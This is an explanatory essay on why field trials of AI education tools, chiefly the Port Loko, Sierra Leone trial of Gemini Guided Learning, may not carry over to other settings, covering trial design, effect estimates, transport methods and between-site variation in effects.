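# Why AI deployment impact studies may not generalize beyond their pilot sites

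## What a field trial of an AI tool measures

An AI deployment impact study measures what happens to people when a school, clinic or farm advisory service starts to use an AI tool. Researchers typically give the tool to some students, patients or farmers and not to others, and later compare the two groups' test scores, health or harvests. The schools, clinics, districts or villages in the trial are called pilot sites. Readers usually want to apply the results somewhere else, called the target setting. A result generalizes if the effect at the pilot sites also holds in the target setting, and there is often reason to doubt that it will.

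An education ministry may read that an AI tutor raised mathematics scores in one district and have to decide whether to buy it for another, where the teachers, pupils and internet connection are all different. Technology companies face the same question of whether results will carry over, but on a larger scale. In November 2026, Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of its Gemini model, to its Search and Classroom products. Guided Learning leads students through a problem with questions and holds back the answer. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that the Classroom rollout is worldwide, for schools that already allow Gemini. As evidence for the rollout, Google cites an eight-week trial in one district of Sierra Leone and early figures from a half-day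 test at the University of Tokyo.

Studies of this kind are still few, but their number is growing quickly. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) includes 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in the March edition. The Stanford University reviewers who counted them cautioned against assuming that the findings apply broadly, even across American schools.

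Developers more often test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score can show that Gemini adds fractions correctly, but not whether a fourteen-year-old who works with Gemini twice a week will add fractions better in December than in October. Outcome-based evaluation tests the student rather than the model. The result can also depend on whether the student still has the tool during the test. In the March edition of the Stanford review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools improve mathematics practice, programming and writing while students have access to them, but that effects are mixed once students work without them.

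### Random assignment

The effect of a tutor on one student is the score she would get with the tutor, Y(1), minus the score she would get without it, Y(0). Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both for the same student in the same term, so researchers estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a group.

Comparing schools that bought the tutor with schools that did not will rarely give that average. Schools that buy software may have more money or keener head teachers, and their students might have scored higher anyway. Baiocchi (2014) calls this unmeasured confounding, which means that the groups already differed before the treatment in unrecorded ways that also affect the outcome. Random assignment removes this problem by using a lottery to choose who gets the tool. Across repeated lotteries, the two groups have the same average Y(0), so the scores of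 the group without the tool can be used to estimate what the other group would have scored without it. Any single lottery can still produce unequal groups by chance.

The argument also assumes that one student's score does not depend on whether another student got the tool, an assumption that Marshall (2016) states formally in *Coarsening Bias*. Classmates and neighbouring farmers talk to each other, so researchers often assign whole classrooms, clinics or villages rather than individuals. This makes their estimates less precise. Students in one classroom share a teacher and tend to score alike, so thirty students from one room provide less information than thirty from thirty rooms.

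### The trial in Port Loko District

The Sierra Leone trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Google DeepMind led the collaboration and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation. *Teaching with Gemini*, the full technical report by the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026), covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms, 16 in grade 7 and 32 in grade 8.

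Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga first registered 81 classrooms and about 4,000 students for the trial reported in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025). The number of grade 8 classrooms then fell only from 37 to 32, but the number of grade 7 classrooms fell from 44 to 16. Students under 13 could not use Gemini, so the researchers dropped classrooms with many younger students if the school had no room to move those students elsewhere. This rule probably accounts for most of the loss.

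Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classrooms to receive Gemini's Guided Learning, for a total of 24 classrooms with it and 24 without. Each classroom with the tool therefore had a counterpart without it in the same school and grade. Many teachers taught both kinds of classroom. All of them had attended the same one-day training, which lasted five to six hours, before the classrooms were assigned.

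In a Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the objectives, students worked in pairs with Gemini, the class discussed what it had learned, and the teacher summed up. One student in each pair typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles each lesson. Teachers wrote the opening prompts. They were to run these lessons in two of the four weekly mathematics periods, or 12 hours over eight weeks, and teach the other periods as usual. Control classrooms kept their standard lessons throughout, so standard teaching was the comparison condition (what people without the tool receive). Google moved the students to a newer Gemini model for the last three weeks.

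EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a field monitor at every school for the whole trial. The monitors charged the devices, stepped in when the technology failed, and logged cancelled lessons and any use of Gemini in control classrooms. Several teachers said afterwards that the internet connection often dropped, and one said it stayed down unless the monitor intervened.

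Google and Fab AI measured the outcome with mathematics tests before and after the intervention, which they hired Oxford MeasurEd, an assessment consultancy, to write and administer. The tests were multiple-choice and on paper, with half of the questions on the term's topics and half on broader or earlier material. Oxford MeasurEd scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. It used item response theory, a statistical method that places students and questions on one scale, so that higher scores on an easier second test would not be mistaken for progress.

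### The effect of assignment

The main result is an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference that assignment to the tool makes, whether or not a student uses it. The effect was +0.258 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare results from tests with different marking scales. A gain of 0.258 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google also converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, which requires further assumptions.

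The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488. If the same trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals constructed this way would contain the true effect. This interval is wide enough to include both almost no effect on the average student and a large one, which makes it hard for a ministry to weigh buying Guided Learning against other uses of the money.

The interval around the headline estimate is wide largely because the researchers assigned whole classrooms rather than individual students. Fab AI's analysis plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, estimates that 35% of the variation in baseline scores lay between classrooms, and that comparing classrooms within the same school and grade cut this share to about 7%. With *m* students per classroom and a share *ρ* of the variation between classrooms, assigning classrooms multiplies the variance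 of the estimate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 30 students and a share of 0.07, the variance roughly triples. The 1,423 students behind the estimate therefore provide about as much information as 470 individually assigned students would.

The team committed in that plan to interpreting two main estimates together. The first uses all 1,637 students who sat the final test and does not adjust for earlier scores. It was 0.216 SD with a standard error of 0.137, which is not statistically significant. The second, the headline figure, uses only the students who sat both tests and adjusts for their baseline scores. Gemini classrooms had started slightly behind, at −0.081 SD against +0.086, so some adjustment was reasonable, and it usually makes estimates more precise. The two estimates are close, but the evidence that the effect is above zero is weaker than it would seem from the headline figure alone.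 Khawar and colleagues uploaded this version of the plan on 27 January 2026, seven weeks after data collection ended. Fab AI states that it had settled the plan before seeing the final scores.

### The effect of use

Students assigned to a tool may not use it as much as the trial requests. Of the 871 students in Guided Learning classrooms, 69.0% reached the requested 12 hours, and classrooms averaged about 15 hours. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) contrasts this with the 5% typical of voluntary educational technology. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because teachers in Port Loko scheduled the sessions during class time and students only had to attend.

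To estimate what the tool does for those who use it, researchers calculate a treatment-on-the-treated effect, the estimated effect for people who used the tool as intended because they were assigned it. Simply comparing heavy users with light users could mislead, since students who attend more may differ in other ways. The method instead treats the lottery as what Baiocchi calls an instrumental variable, which must be unrelated to the hidden differences between people, must change how much they use the tool, and must affect the outcome only through that use. If these conditions hold, researchers can divide the effect of assignment on scores by its effect on use. In Port Loko that is roughly 0.258 divided by 0.69, and the full regression gives +0.380 SD, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.719.

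The third condition is doubtful here. If "use" means reaching 12 hours, the calculation attributes the whole gain to students who reached that threshold and assumes that a student with 11 hours learned nothing from those hours. Marshall shows that such cut-offs inflate estimates whenever smaller doses also have an effect in the same direction. In his example, on schooling and voting in Britain, replacing years of education with a yes-or-no measure of finishing high school tripled the estimated effect.

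Suppose every hour with Gemini adds the same amount, *b*. An average of 15 hours then adds 15*b*, and dividing that by 0.69 gives about 22*b*, although 12 hours add only 12*b*. Fab AI had planned to measure the dose in hours, and *Teaching with Gemini* also reports that estimate, which is +0.016 SD per hour. If that rate is constant, 12 hours add about 0.19 SD, half of the 0.380. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* nonetheless presents +0.38 as the gain of students who reached the recommended amount of use.

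The intent-to-treat effect is usually the better guide for a purchasing decision, since a ministry can supply a tool to classrooms but cannot guarantee that students will use it. But the effect measured in Port Loko depends on the attendance and the monitors there. The same tool would probably have a smaller effect where teachers cancel more sessions.

### Which students gained

Students who began with stronger mathematics gained more. For each additional standard deviation of baseline score, the effect of assignment rose by 0.195 SD (95% interval 0.074 to 0.315). By that estimate, a student one standard deviation above the scale's zero point gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers acknowledge this pattern prominently and say they want students who start out weaker to gain more.

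*Teaching with Gemini* reports a sharper split, between the two grades, only in its appendix. The estimated effect was −0.078 SD in grade 7 and about +0.35 SD in grade 8. The grade 7 estimate comes from 16 classrooms, and the plan had labelled all subgroup comparisons exploratory, so it does not establish that Gemini harms grade 7 students' mathematics. But the average effect clearly depends on the mix of grades. Weighting the two estimates by the number of classrooms in each grade gives about 0.21 SD for the 48 classrooms in the trial and about 0.12 SD for the 81 first planned, more than half of which were in grade 7.

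In the focus groups after the trial, eleven teachers said weak reading and writing were an obstacle, yet students with low reading scores gained about as much as the rest. The effect also did not differ detectably between girls and boys.

### What the lottery secured

A trial has internal validity if it correctly measures the effect for the people, place and time it studied. The Port Loko trial does well on this measure. A lottery decided which classrooms got Gemini, so access did not depend on other differences between classrooms, and an outside firm marked the tests blind. Few students dropped out, with 93.3% of those in Gemini classrooms and 90.7% of those in control classrooms staying to the final test. This 2.6-point gap is statistically detectable, although the post-trial entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists attrition as unrelated to treatment. The gap is far below the ten points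 at which the plan called for extra checks.

The classrooms were less separate than the monitors' logs indicate. The monitors recorded only two incidents, both involving a control student who sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. But in the focus groups, two teachers described planning lessons together across the two arms, and a control teacher mentioned holding extra classes to keep students from falling behind. Both habits would tend to narrow the measured gap, so if they matter, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate.

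The lottery could not show which part of the intervention raised scores. Gemini classrooms also got tablets or computers, paired work, a set lesson structure and on-call technical help, none of which were part of mathematics lessons in control classrooms. The 0.258 SD gain is therefore the effect of the whole package, as the researchers acknowledge, and they describe the teachers' part as no less essential than Gemini's. They also used another Gemini model to classify 113,344 messages between students and Gemini, and found that 76.4% of the tutor's messages posed guiding questions and 2.1% gave direct solutions. Because students shared devices, the researchers could not link conversations to individual students' scores, so they cannot tell whether the questioning produced the gain.

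External validity is the separate question of whether the measured effect holds for other people, places, times, versions of the tool or outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned Gemini to classrooms within the 12 schools, but they did not randomly choose which schools in Sierra Leone took part, so nothing in the procedure makes those 12 resemble the rest of the country, let alone schools abroad. Sierra Leone's education minister, Conrad Sackey, whom Ghahramani quotes, said that the country now had strong evidence that carefully designed AI "can help improve learning outcomes". The trial supports that wording, but predicting that Guided Learning will raise scores by a quarter of a standard deviation in the next district also requires premises about how the two districts compare.

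Fab AI's researchers are running a second trial of nearly the same design in India, with 100 classrooms in seven schools of the City Montessori network. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga et al., 2026) describes the trial, in which students work on Chromebooks in four or five of their nine weekly mathematics lessons. The two trials differ in country, type of school, equipment and amount of use, so if the effect in India is larger or smaller, the difference alone will not show which of these caused it.

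## The assumptions needed to carry an effect to another place

The Port Loko result describes 12 schools over a few weeks in late 2025. An education ministry in another district or country wants to know what will happen in its own schools next year. To get from "it worked there" to "it will work here", the ministry has to add premises about how the two settings compare. Written out in full, there are seven:

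1. People and places respond alike to the tool, once the analyst has allowed for the measured differences between them.
2. The tool is the same.
3. Local conditions are the same, and so is whatever people would receive without the tool.
4. The trial took place in a typical period.
5. The outcome that the researchers measured stands for the benefit that the ministry wants.
6. Delivery survives expansion from a few sites to many.
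7. The effect on one person does not depend on how many others have the tool.

If all seven assumptions hold, the ministry can adjust the trial's estimate for measured differences and use it as a forecast, with sampling error as the only remaining source of error. If one fails, the forecast is no longer justified, though it may still turn out right, since a better model, for example, could make up for a worse internet connection. How closely the assumptions have to hold also depends on the claim. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) point out that "external validity" can mean that a treatment works in both places or that it works equally well in both. A ministry that only needs to know whether Guided Learning helps at all can tolerate larger differences than one that has budgeted for a gain of 0.25 SD.

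Researchers more often list these points as things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, object that such a list does not show when a result may be carried over. They ask instead for "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify the transfer if true. They suspect that authors avoid stating these because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". An author can look prudent by warning of threats, but stating an assumption invites readers to think of ways it could fail.

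The premise about the tool is easy to misunderstand when the tool uses AI. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested. The clinicians may have obtained missing information or corrected bad advice, so the same model could do worse with other clinicians, or with none.

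### Generalizing and transporting

In 1988 the Physicians' Health Study published preliminary results on whether aspirin protects male American doctors from dying of heart disease. Its investigators wondered whether the benefit would extend to doctors who had been unwilling or ineligible to take part, and to American men who were not doctors. They described both as questions of generalizability. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, use the example to distinguish generalizing from transporting. Generalizing means applying a result to the population that the sample came from, here male American doctors. A result is transported when it is applied to people who could not have been in the study, such as teachers and bus drivers.

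Random sampling solves much of the first problem. As Deaton and Cartwright explain, if researchers draw a trial's participants at random from a well-defined population, the trial's average effect is an unbiased estimate of the average effect in that population. A ministry could draw 100 schools at random from its national register, use a second lottery to decide which of them get the tutor, and apply the average effect to the register as a whole without knowing why the tutor works. It would still need the assumptions about the period, the outcome and expansion.

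The Port Loko schools were not a random sample, so applying their results even to the rest of Sierra Leone needs a further argument. Applying results to a later period can also count as transport. Webster-Clark and colleagues apply a chemotherapy trial from 2002–2010 to women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2018–2022, and they treat this as a transport problem because the two groups have no members in common.

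### Reweighting by type of person

The standard method of transport handles differences in who the people are. Researchers divide people into types, estimate the effect for each type in the trial, and average those effects using the shares of each type in the target:

target effect = Σ (effect for type *z* in the trial) × (share of type *z* in the target)

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system that chose the order of Python practice problems for each student. It reports that this personalization raised beginners' performance by 0.215 SD, but that of students with prior Python skill by only 0.008 SD. Beginners made up 53% of the students and skilled students 39%, and the rest had not completed the baseline survey. The weighted average for the two groups is about 0.13 SD. If a quarter of the students at another school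 are beginners, the rest have prior Python skill, and each group responds as it did in the trial, the predicted effect is 0.25 × 0.215 + 0.75 × 0.008, or about 0.06 SD, which is roughly half the trial average.

The estimates for each type are much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. The reported *p*-values imply standard errors of about 0.09 for beginners and 0.11 for skilled students, so the gap between the two groups is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the true effects could be equal. This problem is common with reweighting because a trial large enough to detect an average effect is often too small to show how the effect varies.

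When researchers measure an effect as a simple difference, as in these trials, they need to adjust only for effect modifiers (features of people or places that change the size of the effect) that are more common in one population than in the other. If girls and boys gain equally from Guided Learning, researchers do not need to adjust the result for a ministry whose schools have a higher share of girls than the trial did.

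Webster-Clark and colleagues set out the conditions under which the formula gives the right answer. The trial must first be internally valid. Beyond that, three things must be true:

- **Consistency.** A person would have the same outcome with the tool, or without it, whether she was in the trial or in the target setting. This requires the same version of the tool and rules out any benefit from merely taking part in a study.
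- **Exchangeability.** Among people of the same measured type, average outcomes with the tool are the same in both populations, and so are average outcomes without it.
- **Overlap.** Every type of person in the target also appears in the trial. The reverse is unnecessary, because types that are missing from the target simply get a weight of zero.

The Port Loko trial included no students under 13, so it has no overlap with a class of eleven-year-olds, and reweighting its data cannot produce an estimate for them. A ministry could only extrapolate from older students, assuming the trend continues at younger ages.

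Analysts can apply the formula by weighting each trial participant by how common people like her are in the target relative to the trial. They can also model outcomes in the trial, use the model to predict each target person's outcome with and without the treatment, and average the differences. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and remain unbiased if either the weighting model or the outcome model is right. All of these methods assume exchangeability, so none of them can correct for an important difference between the trial and the target that nobody recorded.

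In practice, the data are often inadequate. Webster-Clark and colleagues had 3,871 women in their chemotherapy trial and 46,739 in the cancer registry they used as the target population. One likely effect modifier was HER2 status, a tumor feature that affects treatment. It was unknown for 53% of the trial patients, who had enrolled when testing was less common, but for only 10% of the registry patients. The researchers had to merge "negative" with "unknown" in both groups. The populations also differed so much in age and HER2 status that weighting could not balance all the other characteristics. A ministry would have the same problem with Port Loko's mathematics scores, which come from a test written for Sierra Leone's curriculum. It would have to give its own students that test or one linked to the same scale.

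Researchers can check part of the exchangeability condition by looking at people who did not get the treatment. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a scoping review, includes a study that compared deaths in the control arm of a colorectal cancer trial with deaths among similarly treated patients in routine care. A ministry could likewise reweight Port Loko's control students to resemble its own students and see whether both groups make the same progress in a term of ordinary lessons. If they don't, the groups differ in some way that the measured variables missed. Similar progress would be encouraging, but this check doesn't test how the ministry's students would do with Gemini.

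### Selection diagrams

Which variables belong in the formula depends on why two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to show where populations might differ. They start with a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. For each possible difference, they add a square with an arrow to the variable concerned. Leaving a variable without a square is a strong assumption, because it means that whatever process produces the variable works identically in both places.

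In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. Age affects the outcome, so the diagram has an arrow from age to outcome and a square pointing at age. No square points at the outcome itself, which means people of the same age respond alike in both cities, so reweighting by age is correct. If a square did point at the outcome, New Yorkers might respond differently at every age, and reweighting could not carry the Los Angeles results over.

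Suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language proficiency, which rises with age and has no influence of its own on the outcome. Suppose also that proficiency differs between the cities. New Yorkers may be older, in which case the effect may differ too and the Los Angeles result may need reweighting. Or the ages may be the same and New Yorkers may learn language skills earlier, in which case the Los Angeles effect applies unchanged. The recorded data would look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that choosing the right formula requires causal knowledge that cannot be obtained from statistics alone.

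A baseline mathematics score may be a stand-in for the trait that determines how much a student gains from Gemini. A fourteen-year-old with a low score in Port Loko may learn quickly but have had few qualified teachers, while one with the same score in a well-staffed district may have struggled despite good teaching. If gains depend on how quickly a student learns, these two students will gain different amounts, and reweighting by score will give the wrong forecast.

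The formula also needs to change for variables that the treatment affects. Pearl and Bareinboim use the example of a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease. For an AI tutor, hours of use play this role, since assigning students the tool leads them to use it, and using it leads to learning. The right weights are then the hours that students in the target would spend if they were assigned the tool. A school without the tool has no record of these hours, but a short pilot could measure them. If the effect per hour in Port Loko, 0.016 SD, were constant and also held in another district, students there who used the tool for only six hours would gain about 0.10 SD.

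### A forecast from the Sierra Leone estimates

*Teaching with Gemini* provides enough detail to try a forecast by baseline skill. The average effect of assignment was 0.258 SD, and it rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of baseline mathematics score. Suppose that a ministry's students score 0.5 SD lower on average than those in Port Loko, on the same scale. If the effect follows a straight line, *a* + *bz*, where *z* is the baseline score, the transport formula reduces to *a* + *b* times the average *z* in the target. The ministry then needs only its students' average score:

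0.258 − 0.5 × 0.195 ≈ 0.16 SD

If the assumptions hold, the ministry should expect a bit more than three-fifths of the Port Loko gain, but it should not be very confident in that forecast. In the model that estimates the slope, the standard errors are 0.111 for the effect at a baseline score of zero and 0.060 for the slope. If the two errors are independent, a 95% interval for the forecast runs from about −0.07 to 0.38 SD. This interval includes zero, so the positive average effect in Port Loko does not show that the average effect would be positive in this weaker population.

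An unmeasured effect modifier could make the forecast much worse. As an invented example, suppose that students who have used a tablet before gain 0.36 SD and others gain 0.06 SD, whatever their mathematics score. If two-thirds of Port Loko's students had used one, the average would be 0.26, as the trial found. If only a third of the ministry's students have, the average falls by 0.10 for that reason alone, and the true effect is about 0.06 SD rather than the forecast 0.16. Researchers couldn't detect this from the Port Loko data unless someone had recorded tablet experience. Google's researchers suspect that digital literacy is one of the main barriers for weaker students.

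School grade may also change the effect, and the researchers did record it. The estimated effect was slightly negative in grade 7 and about 0.35 SD in grade 8. Grade 8 students probably started with higher scores, so some of the apparent rise in effect with skill may be a difference between grades. *Teaching with Gemini* estimates the two patterns in separate models, so it does not show which would remain if one model included both. If only grade mattered, the effect elsewhere could be 0.35 SD in a weak grade 8 class, over twice the forecast, and zero in a strong grade 7 class.

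The forecast can also fail if the relationship is not a straight line. Suppose students need a certain level of mathematics to follow Gemini's questions, so that those who score above −0.2 on the baseline scale gain 0.43 SD and those below it gain nothing. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread seen in Port Loko, this step produces almost exactly the average effect and fitted slope that the trial reported. For a district with the same bell curve moved down by 0.5 SD, however, the step and the line both predict about 0.16 SD, so the ministry would lose nothing by using the line.

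The line's prediction would be less accurate in other districts with the same average. If nearly all students score close to −0.5, the line still predicts a gain of 0.16 SD, but under the step nobody gains anything. If half the students score 0.5 and half score −1.5, the line's prediction is the same, but the true effect is about 0.21 SD. The line is least reliable far from most of the data. It predicts a loss of 0.13 SD for students who score −2, although few students in Port Loko can have scored that low.

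Even the direction of the slope may not carry over to another tool. In the Python trial, the estimated gains went to beginners, the reverse of the pattern in Port Loko. The personalized sequence replaced a fixed one, which its developers say is usually pitched at the middle of the class, so beginners may have had more to gain. A ministry that used Port Loko's slope to forecast the Python tutor's effects would probably adjust in the wrong direction.

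### Supporting causes

Deaton and Cartwright think these difficulties follow from how causes work in general. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with other conditions in place, such as faulty wiring and flammable material. They call such conditions support factors. In their notation, the treatment effect for person *i* is θ(*w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ lists that person's support factors and θ describes how they combine. The average effect in a population is the average of θ(*w*ᵢ), so two populations have the same average effect only if their support factors have the same net effect on average. Deaton and Cartwright see no general reason to expect this.

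In Port Loko, the support factors included charged devices, someone on site to restore the connection, and teachers who gave up half of their mathematics periods. The trial's organizers arranged most of these. A school that turns on Guided Learning in Google Classroom gets the software but has to provide these supports itself.

The function θ can also differ between places. Deaton and Cartwright describe a Rube Goldberg machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A trial in that house would correctly find that kite-flying sharpens pencils. The finding would be useless next door, even with measurements of the neighbours' support factors, because their house has no such machine. A selection diagram represents this difference in θ as a square pointing at the outcome.

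Repeated success does not by itself show that an effect will carry over to a new place. Deaton and Cartwright recall Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, but one morning he wrings its neck. A randomized trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. Similarly, ten successful trials of an AI tutor, all with technical staff on site, would provide little evidence about how it would perform in an eleventh school that has none.

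Deaton and Cartwright accept that results can hold in other places. Conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families whose children attend school or get vaccinated, have worked in many countries because, they argue, the conditions the programme needs are common. Families must want money and not strongly object to school or vaccination, there must be adequate schools and clinics nearby, and the government must care enough to run the scheme. Even though the programmes often work, their estimated effects on school attendance vary widely.

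An AI tutor can work only if the internet connection lasts a whole lesson, students understand the tutor's questions, teachers are willing to use it, and the material matches what students are supposed to learn. Ministry officials could check most of these conditions by visiting twenty schools, which would cost far less than another trial. They could not estimate the size of the effect from these visits, but they could identify places where they should expect no effect.

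The same reasoning applies to drugs, though people more readily assume that their effects are universal. *When randomization is not enough* discusses β-blockers, heart drugs whose trials have given conflicting results. It argues that the drugs have a stable capacity to lower the heart's demand for oxygen, but that their clinical benefit depends on the patients and the health system.

It is also hard to learn from one trial which features of a setting matter. In *Context Matters for Size*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) doubt that differences between people within one setting can be used to predict the effect in another, as researchers often propose. Their example is the return to schooling, the percentage by which an extra year of education raises earnings. Returns were on average higher in cities than in the countryside, which would be the reason to adjust for a country's urban share. But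 rural returns were higher in a quarter of cases, and restricting the comparison to cities increased the variation between countries. The same problem arises in Port Loko, where all 48 classrooms had a field monitor at the school, so comparing them with one another cannot show what happens without one.

### A biased estimate from the right place

Pritchett and Sandefur go further and argue that a ministry may do better to ignore a distant trial in favor of a weaker study done at home. Confounding usually biases a local comparison of users and non-users. A trial from elsewhere avoids that bias but measures the effect in the wrong place. Pritchett and Sandefur compare the two by mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true local effect:

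- error of a local non-experimental estimate = sampling variance + (bias)²
- error of an imported experimental estimate = sampling variance + variance of the true effect across places

Their simplest example concerns class size. In Tennessee, a randomized experiment found that ten more pupils in a class lowered test scores by 0.27 SD. In India, an experiment implied that ten more pupils *raised* scores by 0.064 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pritchett and Sandefur also ran an ordinary regression on the Indian data, without using the random assignment, and got 0.027. Taking the Indian experiment as the truth and leaving sampling error aside, the squared errors are:

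- Indian regression: (0.027 − 0.064)² ≈ 0.0014
- Tennessee experiment: (−0.27 − 0.064)² ≈ 0.112

The imported estimate is off by a third of a standard deviation, while the local regression is off by about a twenty-fifth. The imported estimate's squared error is about eighty times as large. Pritchett and Sandefur also find that the local estimate has the smaller error in the other four bodies of evidence, on class size, private schooling and the return to education. A later version, *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur 2015), reports similar results for microcredit and migration.

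They also argue that when simple regressions give different estimates in different countries, anyone who assumes that a trial's result holds everywhere must also assume that the regressions' biases differ, usually without any evidence for this. Suppose that simple regressions put the benefit of private schooling at 0.4 SD in one country and zero in another, and that a trial in a third country finds 0.2. If 0.2 is the true effect everywhere, the first regression is too high by 0.2 and the second too low by 0.2, so the biases vary widely and run in opposite directions.

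Pritchett and Sandefur's numbers are less reliable than their argument. They call the exercise illustrative, since few places have both kinds of estimate. The Indian estimate they treat as the truth is imprecise, and it comes indirectly from a remedial teaching programme that took some pupils out of class for part of the day. Their comparison for the return to schooling also seems to mix units. It sets a squared error of 0.0012 for local regressions against a variance of 12.25 across countries. The variance is the square of 3.5 percentage points, but the squared error appears to be calculated from proportions. Calculated the same way, the variance is also about 0.0012, and the advantage of local evidence disappears.

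A more basic difficulty in applying the advice to AI is that a local regression needs local users, and Pritchett and Sandefur acknowledge that a truly new technology has none. A ministry considering Guided Learning in 2025 did not have even a biased local estimate to use. Such estimates will become possible as the tool spreads through Google Classroom, but the first schools and students to adopt it are likely to be unusual, so the bias could be large.

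In that situation, the equations still give a rule for choosing between an estimate from another district and a local study. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effect of Guided Learning varies across districts with a standard deviation of 0.15. The Port Loko estimate has a standard error of about 0.115, so using it to forecast the effect in another district gives a typical error of √(0.115² + 0.15²), or about 0.19 SD. A large local study would be more accurate if its bias were smaller than 0.19 SD. Before reweighting, a ministry therefore needs some idea of how much effects vary between districts and how biased local comparisons are.

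### Replies from defenders of trials

Özler, reviewing Pritchett and Sandefur's paper on a World Bank blog, agreed that researchers should learn to live without external validity but found little else in it noteworthy. The class-size example is awkward for Pritchett and Sandefur's case, because they know the Indian regression was nearly right only from an experiment also run in India. A ministry with just the regression would not know whether its bias was 0.04 SD or 0.4 SD. The example supports running more local trials at least as well as it supports relying on a local regression, and Pritchett and Sandefur do call for far more randomization, with fewer claims about what it shows elsewhere.

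Imbens (2018), replying to Deaton and Cartwright in *Comments On*, is more optimistic than they are about how economists use experiments. He sees the spread of trials as part of a "credibility revolution" that began in the late 1980s, when economists started to pay closer attention to whether their data could identify a causal effect. He thinks this greatly improved empirical work and would be disappointed if their criticism led researchers to care less about identification. His argument is a good reason not to return to casual comparisons of users and non-users, but it does not supply any of the seven premises, and Deaton and Cartwright do not deny that a trial can establish an effect where it took place. They and Imbens disagree largely about whether it is more dangerous to trust bad causal estimates or to apply good ones carelessly elsewhere.

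In 2008 Abhijit Banerjee and a co-author proposed a list of proven programmes for the World Bank to expand globally, including smaller classes on the strength of a study in Israel. Pritchett and Sandefur cite the list as a leading example of overreach. But in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg accept that decisions outside the experimental setting remain "inherently subjective", even with large samples. More students in Port Loko would narrow the uncertainty about Port Loko but provide no data on how another district differs, so somebody would still have to judge that difference.

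Banerjee and colleagues want researchers to make such judgements openly, in what they call "structured speculation". Fab AI's second trial of Guided Learning, in India, would be a good place to try it. If the Indian students started 1 SD ahead of Port Loko's on the same scale, the straight line would predict a gain of about 0.45 SD. The researchers could publish that forecast before seeing the results, along with their reasons for expecting it to be too high or too low, such as the extra weekly lessons with Gemini or better ordinary teaching in the control classrooms. They could then use the size of the error to judge how far to trust the next such forecast.

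## How much effects vary between sites, and which sites get studied

The first of the seven premises is that people and places respond alike to a tool after the analyst adjusts for measured differences. This is rarely exactly true, so a ministry needs to know how far off it is likely to be. Between-site variation is how much the true effect differs from place to place, apart from sampling error. Researchers usually express it as a standard deviation across sites, written τ (tau). If τ is zero, the tool has the same effect everywhere, and a good trial in one district is enough for every district. If τ is large compared with the average effect, a tool that helps on average will do nothing or cause harm in many places.

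### The average effect and the effect at the next site

Suppose that researchers have tested an AI tutor in twelve districts. The average effect on test scores is 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.05, and the true effects vary across districts with a τ of 0.15. These numbers give two different 95% intervals:

- average effect across districts: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.10 to 0.30 SD
- effect in the next district: 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.05² + 0.15²), or about −0.11 to 0.51 SD

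The interval for the next district, called a prediction interval, is about three times as wide as the interval for the average, and it includes zero. If a ministry deployed the tutor in a thirteenth district, there would be roughly a 10% chance that it would lower scores there, even though the average effect is clearly positive.

Further trials would shrink the standard error but not τ. Even after a thousand trials, the prediction interval would still run from about −0.09 to 0.49 SD. To narrow it further, researchers would have to find out which features of districts explain the differences in effect and base their forecasts on them.

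Twelve trials give only a rough estimate of τ. Meager (2015) argues in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* that a forecast for the next site must therefore include the uncertainty about both τ and the average. One common correction for twelve trials replaces 1.96 with 2.23, which widens the prediction interval to between −0.15 and 0.55 SD.

Researchers estimate τ by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the observed variance of the trials' estimates, then taking the square root. If each of the twelve trials has a standard error of about 0.087, sampling error alone gives the estimates a variance of 0.0075. If their observed variance is 0.030, the remaining 0.0225, or three-quarters of the total, is variance in the true effects, and τ is 0.15.

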